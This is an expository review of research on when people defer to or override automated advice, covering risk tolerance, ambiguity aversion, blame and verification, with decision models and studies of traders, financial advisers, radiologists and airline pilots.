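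Some participants bet and saw the result every round. The others chose one bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result, which makes betting more attractive to someone who is loss averse. A single bet loses two times in three, but three equal bets lose money overall only if all three fail, because one win more than covers two losses. The chance of all three failing is 8 in 27, or about 30%. A single bet is attractive to people who weigh losses less than 1.25 times as heavily as gains, while for a set of three the limit is about 1.56. Someone who weighs losses 1.4 times as heavily as gains would therefore find only the set of three attractive.

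| Group | Average bet, results every round | Average bet, results every three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | about 45 | about 75 | about 30 |
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |

Traders were more prone to myopic loss aversion than students were. They bet more than students when they saw results every three rounds, but slightly less when they saw results every round, though the second difference could be due to chance. On average across the two arrangements, traders bet about 60 units and students about 57. Whether traders seemed more willing to take risks than students therefore depended on how often they saw their results. The trader group also included clerks and exchange staff, although many of them had traded before. Larson, List and Metcalfe later ran a field experiment with professional traders (*Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, 2016),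 and their summary, *Myopic Loss Aversion*, also reports the bias.

The risks financial advisers take themselves differ from the risks they recommend. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 424 independent German advisers and 450 lay people who had passed a basic test of financial knowledge. The advisers kept about 53% of their own portfolios in risky assets, and the lay group about 30%. On a game that scores risk tolerance from 1 to 99, advisers averaged 41.6 and lay people 34.6. That gap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen adviser would be more risk tolerant than a randomly chosen lay person about 58% of the time.

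Each participant then recommended how much five invented clients should put into risky assets. Rumpf and colleagues estimated that an adviser would recommend about 4.5 percentage points less than a lay person with the same risk tolerance, portfolio and other characteristics. Being an adviser thus seems to make people more careful with a client's money than their own attitudes would suggest. Participants who were more risk tolerant or held riskier portfolios still recommended more risk.

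These results come from 2015, and only about 4% of the invited advisers completed the survey. About 90% of the advisers were men, compared with 60% of the lay group, which could account for some of the difference in risk tolerance. The clients were imaginary and nobody earned a commission, which helps the study measure what advisers believe but makes it a weaker guide to what they tell paying customers.

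The clearest evidence on physicians compares them with their colleagues. In a 1995 study, Steven Pearson and colleagues gave a short questionnaire on risk-taking to physicians who treated emergency patients with chest pain at a university hospital. The physicians most willing to take risks, by their scores, admitted 31% of their patients, while the least willing admitted 53%. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' clinical condition. Scores on a separate questionnaire, about how stressful the physicians found uncertainty, did not predict whom they admitted. The study shows that people in the same job can differ a great deal, but it cannot show whether physicians are more cautious than pilots or traders.

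### Whether the stereotypes are usable

It is reasonable to say that pilots are cautious about the dangers they train for, though the evidence is a small study. That caution is a poor guide to how they would bet money or answer an abstract problem about deaths. The claim that traders are bold is weaker, even within finance, because changing how often traders saw their results was enough to reverse the comparison with students. Chang's review cites an estimate that risk-taking varies seven times as much within a person as between people. An employer who wants someone with a certain attitude to risk would therefore learn more from testing candidates on decisions like those in the job than from their previous profession.

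Research on whether risk tolerance affects deference also depends on how risk tolerance is measured. A pilot who is cautious in the cockpit may not appear cautious on a lottery task. If researchers use a cockpit scenario instead, they may be unable to separate caution from knowledge. A better test would describe a decision from the job and state the probability and severity of each outcome, so that novices and experts judge the same risk. Researchers could then add a general self-rating of risk tolerance to see whether any effect extends beyond the job.

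## How risk tolerance could change the choice to defer

Caution can make a person rely on a machine more or less, depending on the kinds of mistakes it makes and who bears the consequences. But in the simplest case, risk tolerance makes no difference.

### When only being right matters

Suppose a radiologist has to say whether a scan shows a tumor, and that every right answer is equally good and every wrong answer equally bad. She is right on 70% of scans and her software on 80%. If u stands for how much she values an outcome, the benefit of following the software is:

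$$[0.80\,u(\text{right}) + 0.20\,u(\text{wrong})] - [0.70\,u(\text{right}) + 0.30\,u(\text{wrong})] = 0.10\,[u(\text{right}) - u(\text{wrong})]$$

In this case, anyone who would rather be right than wrong does better by deferring to the software, whatever their risk tolerance. Deferring and relying on one's own judgment are both gambles between being right and being wrong, and the software is more likely to be right.

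She has to choose only when she and the software disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, the software is right and she is wrong on 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% of scans, and the reverse happens on 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%. The software is therefore right in about 63% of disagreements. She may know something that changes those odds, for example that the software often mistakes old scars for tumors. That would be a good reason to overrule it, but one unrelated to her risk tolerance.

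Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, gave 200 students in Wolfsburg, Germany, almost exactly this choice. The students first earned money through 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. They then chose whether a robo-adviser (an automated investment program) or a human expert would make an investment decision for them. With the robo-adviser, they had a 70% chance of ending up with €5 and a 30% chance of ending up with €2. With the expert, the chances were 60% and 40%. Half the students started with €5 and could lose €3, while the others started with €2 and could gain €3.

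The robo-adviser was the better choice for everyone, and 84% chose it. But 23 of the 100 students who faced a loss chose the expert, compared with 9 of the 100 who stood to gain. The researchers had expected the threat of a loss to push people toward the robo-adviser. Loss aversion can't explain this result, because someone who minds losing €3 twice as much as they would enjoy gaining it has twice as much reason to take the better odds. Differences in risk tolerance can't explain it either. The researchers compared two situations and did not measure each student's attitude to risk.

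Perhaps some students doubted the stated odds, or expected to regret losing hard-earned money to a machine. Bizer and colleagues suggest that the loss felt more serious than the missed gain. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) had already examined how the seriousness of a mistake affects the choice, and Bizer and colleagues report that people in such experiments rejected algorithms more often when the consequences were severe. They also cite a conflicting 2023 study by Yongling Lin and colleagues, in which whether people faced a gain or a loss affected their trust in a human's advice but not in a computer's.

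Some people may simply want to decide for themselves. For the radiologist, deciding for herself would outweigh the software's advantage if it were worth more to her than a tenth of the difference between a right and a wrong answer. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let participants delegate decisions to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers suggest that apparent distrust of algorithms may be a wish to stay in control.

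*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) measured risk tolerance in a task close to the simple case. In the study, 85 online workers in the United States judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about half the time. Afterward, they made a series of choices between safer and riskier gambles that could earn them up to $3.85. The number of safe choices did not predict how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right. When the AI was wrong, people were about a tenth of a percentage point less likely to keep their own right answer for each extra safe choice they made, which is a negligible difference.

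The simple model predicts this result, since a mistake on a genuine review cost as much as a mistake on a fake one. But the study could easily have missed an effect, because only 8% of the participants counted as risk tolerant and people were right on about half the reviews, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also suspect that the gambles didn't capture how people really behave toward risk.

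The researchers also varied the stakes. On half the reviews, some participants lost 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each wrong answer. They followed correct advice only slightly more often than participants on fixed pay (an effect of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1) and were no more accurate overall.

### When some errors are much larger than others

Risk tolerance matters when mistakes differ in size. Suppose a trader's own judgment always does 10 units worse than the best possible decision. The machine's judgment matches the best decision in 95% of cases and does 150 units worse in the other 5%.

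| | Loss in 95% of cases | Loss in 5% of cases | Mean loss | Mean squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Machine | 0 | 150 | 7.5 | 1,125 |

A trader who cares only about the average loss should follow the machine. One who weighs losses by their square should keep her own judgment, because she treats a loss of 150 as 225 times as bad as a loss of 10, instead of 15 times. Much milder caution has the same effect. If a loss of L counts as Lᵏ, the machine is worse whenever 0.05 × 150ᵏ is greater than 10ᵏ, which is true for any k above about 1.11.

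If the roles are reversed, so that the machine always loses 10 and the trader usually loses nothing but occasionally loses 150, a cautious trader should follow the machine, even though she loses 2.5 units more on average by doing so, and a bold one should trust herself. Dietvorst and Bharti's suggestion that people choose human forecasters in the hope of a superb forecast applies to cases like this, where the human is less predictable than the machine. A cautious profession may therefore defer more than a bold one if people make the rare, enormous mistakes, and less if machines make them.

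Small mistakes can have the same effect if a machine makes many of them at once. Imagine a bank that decides on 1,000 loans a year and loses one unit for each wrong decision. Its loan officers are wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another, so the bank loses close to 300 units every year. A model makes no mistakes in four years out of five but is wrong on every loan in the fifth. Its average error rate is 20%, so it loses 200 units a year on average, but it loses 1,000 in the bad year. The officers and the model are as accurate as the radiologist and her software, yet a bank that judges each year's loss by its square should keep its officers. In this example, risk tolerance matters to someone responsible for all the loans, though it is irrelevant to any single one.

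Caution can also lead people to move only partway toward a machine's estimate. Suppose a trader values a share at 40 and a machine values it at 60, with an 80% chance that the machine is exactly right and a 20% chance that she is. Adopting 60 would minimize her average error, but choosing 56 would minimize her average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. If she chose 56, her weight of advice would be 0.8, which might look like distrust but would only reflect her dislike of large errors.

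Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, tested whether risk tolerance predicts delegation to an algorithm. They recruited 550 people from Sweden's working population, excluding anyone in finance. In each of 25 decisions, participants divided 100 kronor across two or five assets, and a coin toss determined the returns. Participants could then delegate their decisions to a randomly assigned money manager, which was either an investment algorithm, a finance professional who would earn whatever the client earned, or one paid a flat fee. About 38% of participants delegated to the algorithm, 26% to the professional who shared their earnings and 17% to the one on a flat fee.

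Participants rated their own risk tolerance, and the ratings made no detectable difference to whether they delegated. A person one standard deviation more risk tolerant was 0.1 percentage points more likely to delegate to the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Across all three types of manager, the estimate was 1.1 points, with a margin of about 4.

The study's design may explain this result. Clients who delegated also chose how much risk the manager should take, from 1 to 4, and the algorithm guaranteed a fixed return at the lowest setting. Cautious clients therefore had no reason to avoid the algorithm for fear of a large loss, and bold clients could have it take more risk. The study suggests that risk tolerance matters little when users can set the machine's level of risk. It does not show whether the same is true of an alarm or a diagnostic program whose mistakes the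 user cannot adjust.

### When the machine's reliability is unknown

The radiologist may know that she is right 70% of the time but know only that a new program is right somewhere between 60% and 90% of the time. If she thinks every figure in that range is equally likely, the chance that the program is right about the next scan is 75%, the midpoint, so she should follow it whatever her risk tolerance.

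Many people don't reason this way, because they dislike unknown probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, people choose one of two urns and bet on drawing a red ball from it. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it if the bet is on black. This is ambiguity aversion, and a person can have it without being averse to known risks.

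A simple way to model ambiguity aversion is to give the worst case a weight w and the best case the rest. The program then seems as good as:

$$0.60\,w + 0.90\,(1 - w) = 0.90 - 0.30\,w$$

This falls below the radiologist's own 0.70 when w is more than two thirds, so a strongly ambiguity-averse radiologist would keep her own judgment. But ambiguity aversion could also lead her to defer to the program. If she knew only that her own accuracy was between 50% and 90%, she would score her own judgment at 0.90 − 0.40w, which is lower than the program's score for any weight above zero. People who have never tracked their mistakes are in this position, even if they feel sure of themselves.

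Ambiguity aversion may partly be reasonable suspicion of people who know more. Chen's explanation in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* is that someone else usually knows what is in Ellsberg's urn. When Chen removed that advantage but left the probabilities unknown, participants came to prefer the ambiguous bet. A hospital has similar grounds for suspicion when it buys software from a company that knows the software's error rate but won't publish it.

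To test whether people especially dislike uncertainty about machines, researchers have to separate that attitude from beliefs about accuracy. *Measuring natural source dependence* gives the example of an investor who would rather bet on a domestic stock than a foreign one, both when betting that the stock will rise and when betting that it will fall. The investor can't believe that the domestic stock is more likely both to rise and to fall, so the preference must concern the source of the uncertainty. Similarly, if someone would rather bet on a human's forecast than a machine's, both when betting that the forecast is right and when betting that it is wrong, beliefs about accuracy can't explain their attitude toward machines.

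The most direct test, *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity*, used a laboratory experiment with real payments to measure people's attitudes toward ambiguity in financial forecasts by human analysts and by machine learning. Participants tended to seek ambiguity rather than avoid it, to a similar degree for both kinds of forecast. They also expected the machine's forecasts to be more accurate, and this optimism predicted greater trust in the machine.

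Participants reacted too little to changes in how likely a forecast was to be accurate. For example, they might treat a rise from 60% to 90% as a rise from 70% to 80%. The least sensitive participants were also less likely to act on their beliefs about which analyst was better. Participants who knew more about finance were less sensitive. If experts in other fields are similar, they could know that a machine is accurate and still not rely on it as much as they should.

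Other experiments suggest that unknown reliability doesn't always put people off. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked 311 students in Osaka to predict stock prices 30 days ahead. The students could buy forecasts from one of three sources: an algorithm, a group of financial analysts or a group of other students. Nobody told them how accurate any of these were.

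| Source of advice | Average offer (points) | Highest price at which advice paid off on average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.0 | 0 |
| Analysts | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Students | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Students offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts, which were the least accurate, although the gap between the algorithm and the analysts could be due to chance. Those who received advice moved about 80% of the way toward it if it came from the algorithm or the analysts. In a second experiment, more frequent and detailed feedback did not stop them from overpaying. The researchers did not test ambiguity aversion, but these students, lacking information, seem to have assumed that algorithms forecast well.

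Even a published track record may affect people's beliefs differently depending on whether it belongs to a machine or a person. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 online participants series of eight attempts, each marked as a success or a failure, and asked whether they would count on the next attempt succeeding. The series were identical, but some participants read that they came from an AI, others from a human forecaster and others from dice. A better record raised people's expectations most for the human and least for the dice, with the AI in between. People might therefore need to see a longer run of successes from a machine than from a person to be equally confident in it.

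Uncertainty about reliability also makes it worth trying the machine out. Suppose a program is equally likely to be right 60% or 90% of the time, and the radiologist has 100 scans to read. She can expect 70 right answers if she always relies on herself and 75 if she always follows the program. If she follows it for 20 scans, learns how accurate it is, and then relies on whichever of them is more accurate, she can expect about 79.

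But she can learn only if she finds out whether the program was right. If she overrules its mark and sends the patient home, there may be no biopsy to show who was correct. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* describes research by Francis de Véricourt that shows how this can lead people to keep overriding a machine they don't inherently distrust. A radiologist who starts out cautious about an unfamiliar program may never collect the evidence that would change her mind.

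It remains unclear how much ambiguity aversion itself reduces deference. Researchers at VNU University of Economics and Business in Vietnam registered a trial on this question, *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, in August 2026. They plan to vary how they describe an adviser's reliability while keeping the expected reliability the same, and to finish by the end of December.

### When false alarms and misses do different harm

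A machine's recommendation combines an estimate of how likely something is with a judgment about how bad each mistake would be, so a person can accept the estimate but reject the judgment.

Suppose software estimates that a scan has a probability p of showing a tumor. If the radiologist orders a biopsy, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p. If she doesn't, the chance of a miss is p. Assuming that right decisions cost nothing, she should order the biopsy when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

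$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1 - p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Rearranging this gives the action threshold, the probability above which she should act:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If the software's designers considered a missed tumor nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, they would have it recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of a tumor is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The radiologist considers a miss only four times as bad, because her patient is frail and a biopsy would be more dangerous than usual. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the software estimates a 15% chance of a tumor, it recommends a biopsy and she declines, although she fully believes the estimate. A researcher who saw only the recommendation and her decision might call this algorithm aversion. Displaying the 15% would make the source of the disagreement easier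 to see.

Risk tolerance can change the threshold too. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, someone who weighs harms by their square will treat it as 81 times as bad and act on any probability above about 1.2%. Different thresholds could explain why the more cautious physicians in Pearson's study admitted more of their patients with chest pain, though that study was not about deference to machines.

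A low threshold would make people more likely to follow a machine's alarms and less likely to follow its all-clears. Imagine that a cautious physician follows 95 out of 100 alarms but only 60 out of 100 all-clears, because she fears missing something. A bolder colleague follows 70 alarms and 85 all-clears. Both follow the machine 155 times out of 200. Researchers who counted only overall deference would conclude that risk tolerance made no difference, even though the cautious physician would make more commission errors and the bold one more omission errors. The experiments on hotel reviews and investments could not have found this pattern, because they gave participants no reason to fear one of these mistakes more than the other.

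### When following and overriding attract different blame

The same mistake may also have different consequences for the person who makes it, depending on whether they followed the machine. In the earlier example, the radiologist is right 70% of the time and her software is right 80% of the time. Suppose each mistake does her 10 units of harm. Blame from her hospital can add another 10.

| Which mistakes attract extra blame | Expected cost of following | Expected cost of overriding | Cheaper choice |
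|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 × 10 = 2 | 0.30 × 10 = 3 | Follow |
| Mistakes made by overriding | 0.20 × 10 = 2 | 0.30 × 20 = 6 | Follow |
| Mistakes made by following | 0.20 × 20 = 4 | 0.30 × 10 = 3 | Override |

In the last case she should reject advice that is better than her own judgment, because the hospital punishes her more for trusting a machine than for trusting herself. In the second, she might follow the software even when she has good reason to think it is wrong about a particular scan. Neither choice shows much about how reliable she thinks the software is.

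A professional's risk tolerance determines how much extra blame it takes for her to stop following the software. If she cares only about her average loss, she will stop once the extra blame for following it exceeds 5 units. If she squares each loss before averaging, about 2.25 units are enough. Two colleagues under the same rules could therefore behave differently because one is more cautious, but changing the rules could make them behave the same way.

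The Swedish study offers some support for the idea that blame matters. Holzmeister and colleagues asked clients how prone they were to shifting blame onto others. Across all three types of manager, clients one standard deviation more prone to this were 4.5 percentage points more likely to delegate. The estimate for the algorithm alone was similar, at 5.3 points, but could be due to chance. These clients were investing small sums for themselves and had no employer to answer to, so at most they were avoiding blaming themselves. Trust mattered much more. Clients whose trust in investment algorithms was one standard deviation higher were 17.4 points more likely to delegate to the algorithm.

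### Risk-takers and conflicting advice

*When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and Banerjee, 2025) reports the largest direct test, with 804 adults who had invested in the stock market or were interested in doing so. Each participant saw opposite recommendations about a stock from an AI algorithm and a group of analysts, one to buy and the other to sell. Participants rated how much they intended to follow each recommendation, from 1 to 7. They also rated their willingness to take risks by responding to several statements, including one about whether safety mattered more to them than returns.

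Participants who were more willing to take risks were more inclined to follow the algorithm (correlation 0.23), but they were also more inclined to follow the analysts (correlation 0.26), even though one recommendation was to buy and the other to sell. Risk tolerance seems to have predicted a general readiness to act on investment advice, with no preference for machines.

People's attitude to algorithms correlated far more strongly with the intention to follow the algorithm (0.69) than their risk tolerance did. Risk-takers tended to like algorithms, and this accounts for most of their greater willingness to follow one. The published correlations imply that, among people with the same attitude to algorithms, the correlation between risk tolerance and following the algorithm would be only about 0.02. But that figure is an average. When Pal and colleagues split participants into two groups near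 the middle of the attitude scale, the relationship ran in opposite directions in the two groups.

| Attitude to algorithms | Intention to follow the algorithm, less willing to take risks | Intention to follow the algorithm, more willing to take risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable | 3.09 | 2.74 |
| Favorable | 4.24 | 4.98 |

Risk-takers were more inclined than cautious people to follow the recommendation if they liked algorithms, and less inclined if they disliked them. The researchers suggest that cautious people who dislike algorithms may still see one as a safety net that spares them from making a risky decision alone. Another possibility is that risk-takers act more decisively on whatever they already believe, while cautious people stay nearer the middle of the scale.

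The results could fit two of the conditions that make risk tolerance relevant. Investments can lose a little or a lot, and participants knew nothing about the past accuracy of either source. The study can't separate these explanations because the researchers varied neither the size of the possible losses nor what participants knew about accuracy. Participants also had no money at stake and reported what they intended to do instead of making a decision.

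Most participants in these experiments were lay people, students or online workers. Professionals differ from them in ways that seem important under the model: they may know their own error rates, they see the same machine fail or succeed hundreds of times, and they answer to employers and courts for their mistakes. A trader with the same risk tolerance as one of Pal's participants could therefore respond differently to the same conflicting advice.

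## How pilots check automated advice

An airline pilot sees the same systems work correctly on flight after flight, and she is responsible for the consequences if one fails. She can follow a system, overrule it, or check it against her other instruments. Checking well helps her tell correct advice from incorrect advice, whereas becoming more skeptical would only make her less likely to follow advice, whether or not it was correct.

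### Why reliable systems discourage checking

A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

$$p \times q \times L > k$$

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss the pilot would avoid, and k is the burden of checking in time and attention. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is false, a look at the other instruments exposes 90% of false alerts, and acting on a false alert does 10,000 times as much harm as the time and attention lost to a check. The expected benefit of checking is then 0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 9 times the burden, so the pilot should always check.

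But checking will seem like wasted effort to the pilot until she meets a false alert, and she has a 61% chance of meeting none in 500 alerts. If engineers made the system ten times more reliable, the expected benefit of a check would fall to 0.9, and skipping it would be sensible on average. A cautious pilot who gives extra weight to large losses might still check. In theory, then, cautious pilots should check more than bold ones. They would follow the system about as often, because it is nearly always right, but make fewer errors.

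Even a diligent check can fail if the displays are hard to interpret. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had selected the wrong mode, in which their setting of "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The cockpit setup looks very similar in both modes.

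Written procedures can counter the temptation to skip checks because they tell pilots when to check, however much they trust the system. In *By the Book*, Bhana (2010) surveyed pilots at a US airline about automation complacency, which means no longer supervising and monitoring automation properly. She concluded that good written guidance reduces it. But the survey covered only 4.5% of the airline's pilots, who may not have noticed or admitted their own lapses.

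### The false engine fire

The best-known evidence on whether pilots check automated advice comes from simulator studies that the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran in the 1990s. Their participants were professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could help confirm an engine fire.

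During the flight, the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Many of them apparently believed they had met this standard. According to Mosier, pilots "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. The researchers called this phantom memory.

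The pilots' phantom memory of other evidence suggests that they thought they had checked the alert. Shutting down an engine on a single alert could be a reasonable gamble, since ignoring a real fire may be far worse than losing a healthy engine, but pilots who had knowingly taken that gamble would have had no need to cite other evidence. Phantom memory also means that an investigator who relied on interviews could record a check that never took place.

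Aviation Today also reports a study by other researchers in which 75% of crews whose equipment automatically detected faults shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The difference suggests that the automation contributed to the shutdowns, in addition to any general readiness among pilots to turn off a suspect engine.

### What the aid gave students and what it cost them

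Pilots need automation to fly a modern airliner, so it is hard to compare pilots who have it with pilots who don't. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka made the comparison with 80 students. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

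The session included 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

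Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Even so, the aid improved overall performance by about five events.

On the 94 events with an instruction, the students averaged about nine mistakes, counting both the wrong instructions they followed and the correct ones they failed to carry out. Obeying every instruction would have led to only six mistakes, so obeying less would not necessarily have helped. To make fewer than six, students had to look at the gauges, which would have exposed every wrong instruction.

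The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy and had a perfect source of information on the same screen. They thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

The students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and virtually all the pilots followed the false fire alert. These rates are not directly comparable because the students faced six minor errors in an abstract task, while the pilots faced one apparent emergency. Comparing them therefore cannot show whether being a pilot makes someone more or less likely to defer.

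### Whether people ignore the other instruments or never look

People might follow wrong instructions because they don't check the other instruments, or because they check them but believe the computer instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 other students to imagine hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to turn off. The stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied between choices, and the airport was either near or far.

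On average, students showed no preference for the computer and usually followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look for conflicting information. The scenario makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because students had that information in front of them and were not flying at the same time.

The students' choices did not depend on the distance to the airport, although turning off the wrong engine would be more dangerous far from one. This fits the simple case in which only being right matters. At a given distance, a wrong choice was equally dangerous whether the computer or the gauges had led to it, so greater danger gave students no reason to switch sources.

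Stakes did matter in two other scenarios, where one source recommended action and the other recommended none. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. They tended to follow whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially if failing to act could release radiation. In the other, 69 students imagined driving at night and getting a warning of engine trouble. They favored stopping in a safe neighborhood but not in a dangerous one. The danger affected which mistake the students wanted to avoid, and they showed no general preference for computers over gauges.

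Skitka also gave the students personality questionnaires. None measured risk tolerance, and the closest measure was discomfort with ambiguity. Students who scored higher on it followed the computer slightly more in the car scenario (correlation 0.26), but not in the other two. The only significant predictor was closed-mindedness in the aircraft scenario and a preference for order in the reactor scenario. Skitka tested about ten scales in each scenario, so even if none of the traits mattered, each scenario had roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

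### Adding a second person, a reminder or a warning

If people make these errors because they don't look, a second person or a reminder should help. Skitka tested both with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the displays and solved multiplication problems. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

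Neither measure had a significant effect. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. With 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, the study could easily have missed a difference of half an error. The co-pilots also had the multiplication problems to solve, so the result does not show that an attentive second pilot would be useless.

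Only one form of training worked better. Students who learned that they could verify the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who learned that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group also learned that people tend to rely on such aids too much, what the two kinds of error are and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. In Skitka's report the training did not reduce omission errors, but the team's journal article on the crew studies reports that it did in students, so it is unclear which errors this training prevents.

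The researchers ran a parallel study with professional two-person crews at NASA's Ames Research Center. They also made these errors, despite display changes and explicit training to verify, and some again remembered signs of a fire that had not been there. Skitka notes that the study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it cannot show how much the second pilot helped.

The best predictors of the professionals' performance were how well they had done on a comparison flight and how important the event was. Pilots with the same job therefore seem to differ consistently in how well they monitor automation, and they pay more attention when a mistake would matter more. The researchers did not establish whether risk tolerance explains any of these differences.

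### Feeling responsible

In the original study of professional pilots, making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for both their performance and how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

One possible reason for the contrast is that professional pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's demands add little. Pilots still differ in how far they treat the automation's mistakes as their own. The students' results are consistent with this, as those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

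Neither result proves that feeling responsible makes people check. The researchers found the pattern among pilots only after the experiment, when they looked for differences between those who erred and those who did not. Checking carefully may also make pilots feel more accountable. An airline might still benefit from hiring people who already feel responsible, even if new rules could not create that feeling.

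These studies also cannot show whether pilots check more because their own lives are at stake. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine in a simulator is in no physical danger, and De Morais's questionnaire on flight hazards did not test whether pilots would check a machine's advice.

### Flight hours

Pilots with more flight hours should be better at recognizing a wrong recommendation, but they have also seen the automation be right more often. Mosier argues that experience can work against pilots in a computerized cockpit because they tend to see what they expect. A novice may calculate when to start descending, whereas an experienced pilot can tell by looking out of the window. This kind of recognition works well when looking at a runway but badly when reading a screen on which the same number means different things in different modes.

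Phantom memory illustrates the argument but does not prove it, because it does not show that pilots with fewer flight hours would remember more accurately. The NASA experiment on planning diversions cannot settle the question either, because 11 of its 12 pilots had more than 10,000 hours. Total hours also reflect both general flying skill and exposure to automation. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare pilots with similar total hours but different amounts of time in automated aircraft.

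Time pressure may affect how thoroughly pilots check automated advice. In a 2007 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots took longer and double-checked more when they saw conflicting information. But when they had to diagnose a problem quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate. Checking takes time, so even a pilot who intends to verify everything may stop doing so when several things go wrong at once.

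### When the stakes change during the job

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, reports the closest test of how risk in a situation affects checking. In this 2016 NASA experiment, 12 airline pilots acted as ground operators who had to find new destinations for aircraft that could not land as planned. A planning program recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. Each pilot handled six scenarios with six aircraft each, for 432 decisions in total across the group.

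For half the aircraft, the best option had an 80% to 100% chance of a successful landing at the first attempt, compared with 40% to 65% for the others. Failure meant abandoning the approach, which is disruptive but not a crash. The program displayed only its recommendation in some scenarios, added the chance of success in others, and also gave its reasons in the rest.

The researchers counted a pilot as verifying a recommendation if the pilot looked at the airport weather or landing charts behind it. They counted requests for information about other airports separately, as exploration.

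| What pilots did | No estimate shown | Low risk shown | High risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified the recommendation | 62–65% | 28–34% | 41–44% |
| Explored other airports | 73–74% | 37–38% | 76–78% |

Pilots verified significantly more when the program gave no estimate or reasons. According to the paper's abstract, they also verified more when risk was high, but the overall difference (49% compared with 43%) was not statistically significant. Risk clearly affected exploration. Pilots also accepted fewer recommendations for high-risk aircraft (73% to 86%, depending on the display) than for low-risk ones (79% to 95%). That difference was barely significant, and one sentence in the paper has it in the opposite direction.

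The pilots reacted to risk only when the program displayed it. Without an estimate, they explored about equally often for both kinds of aircraft, even though they could call up the same weather and runway data. They were relying on the program's estimates to decide when to be careful. If it had wrongly rated a dangerous airport as safe, they would probably have checked its advice less, despite the danger. The program always recommended the option that its own calculations ranked best, so the experiment did not test this and cannot show whether the extra exploration led to better decisions.

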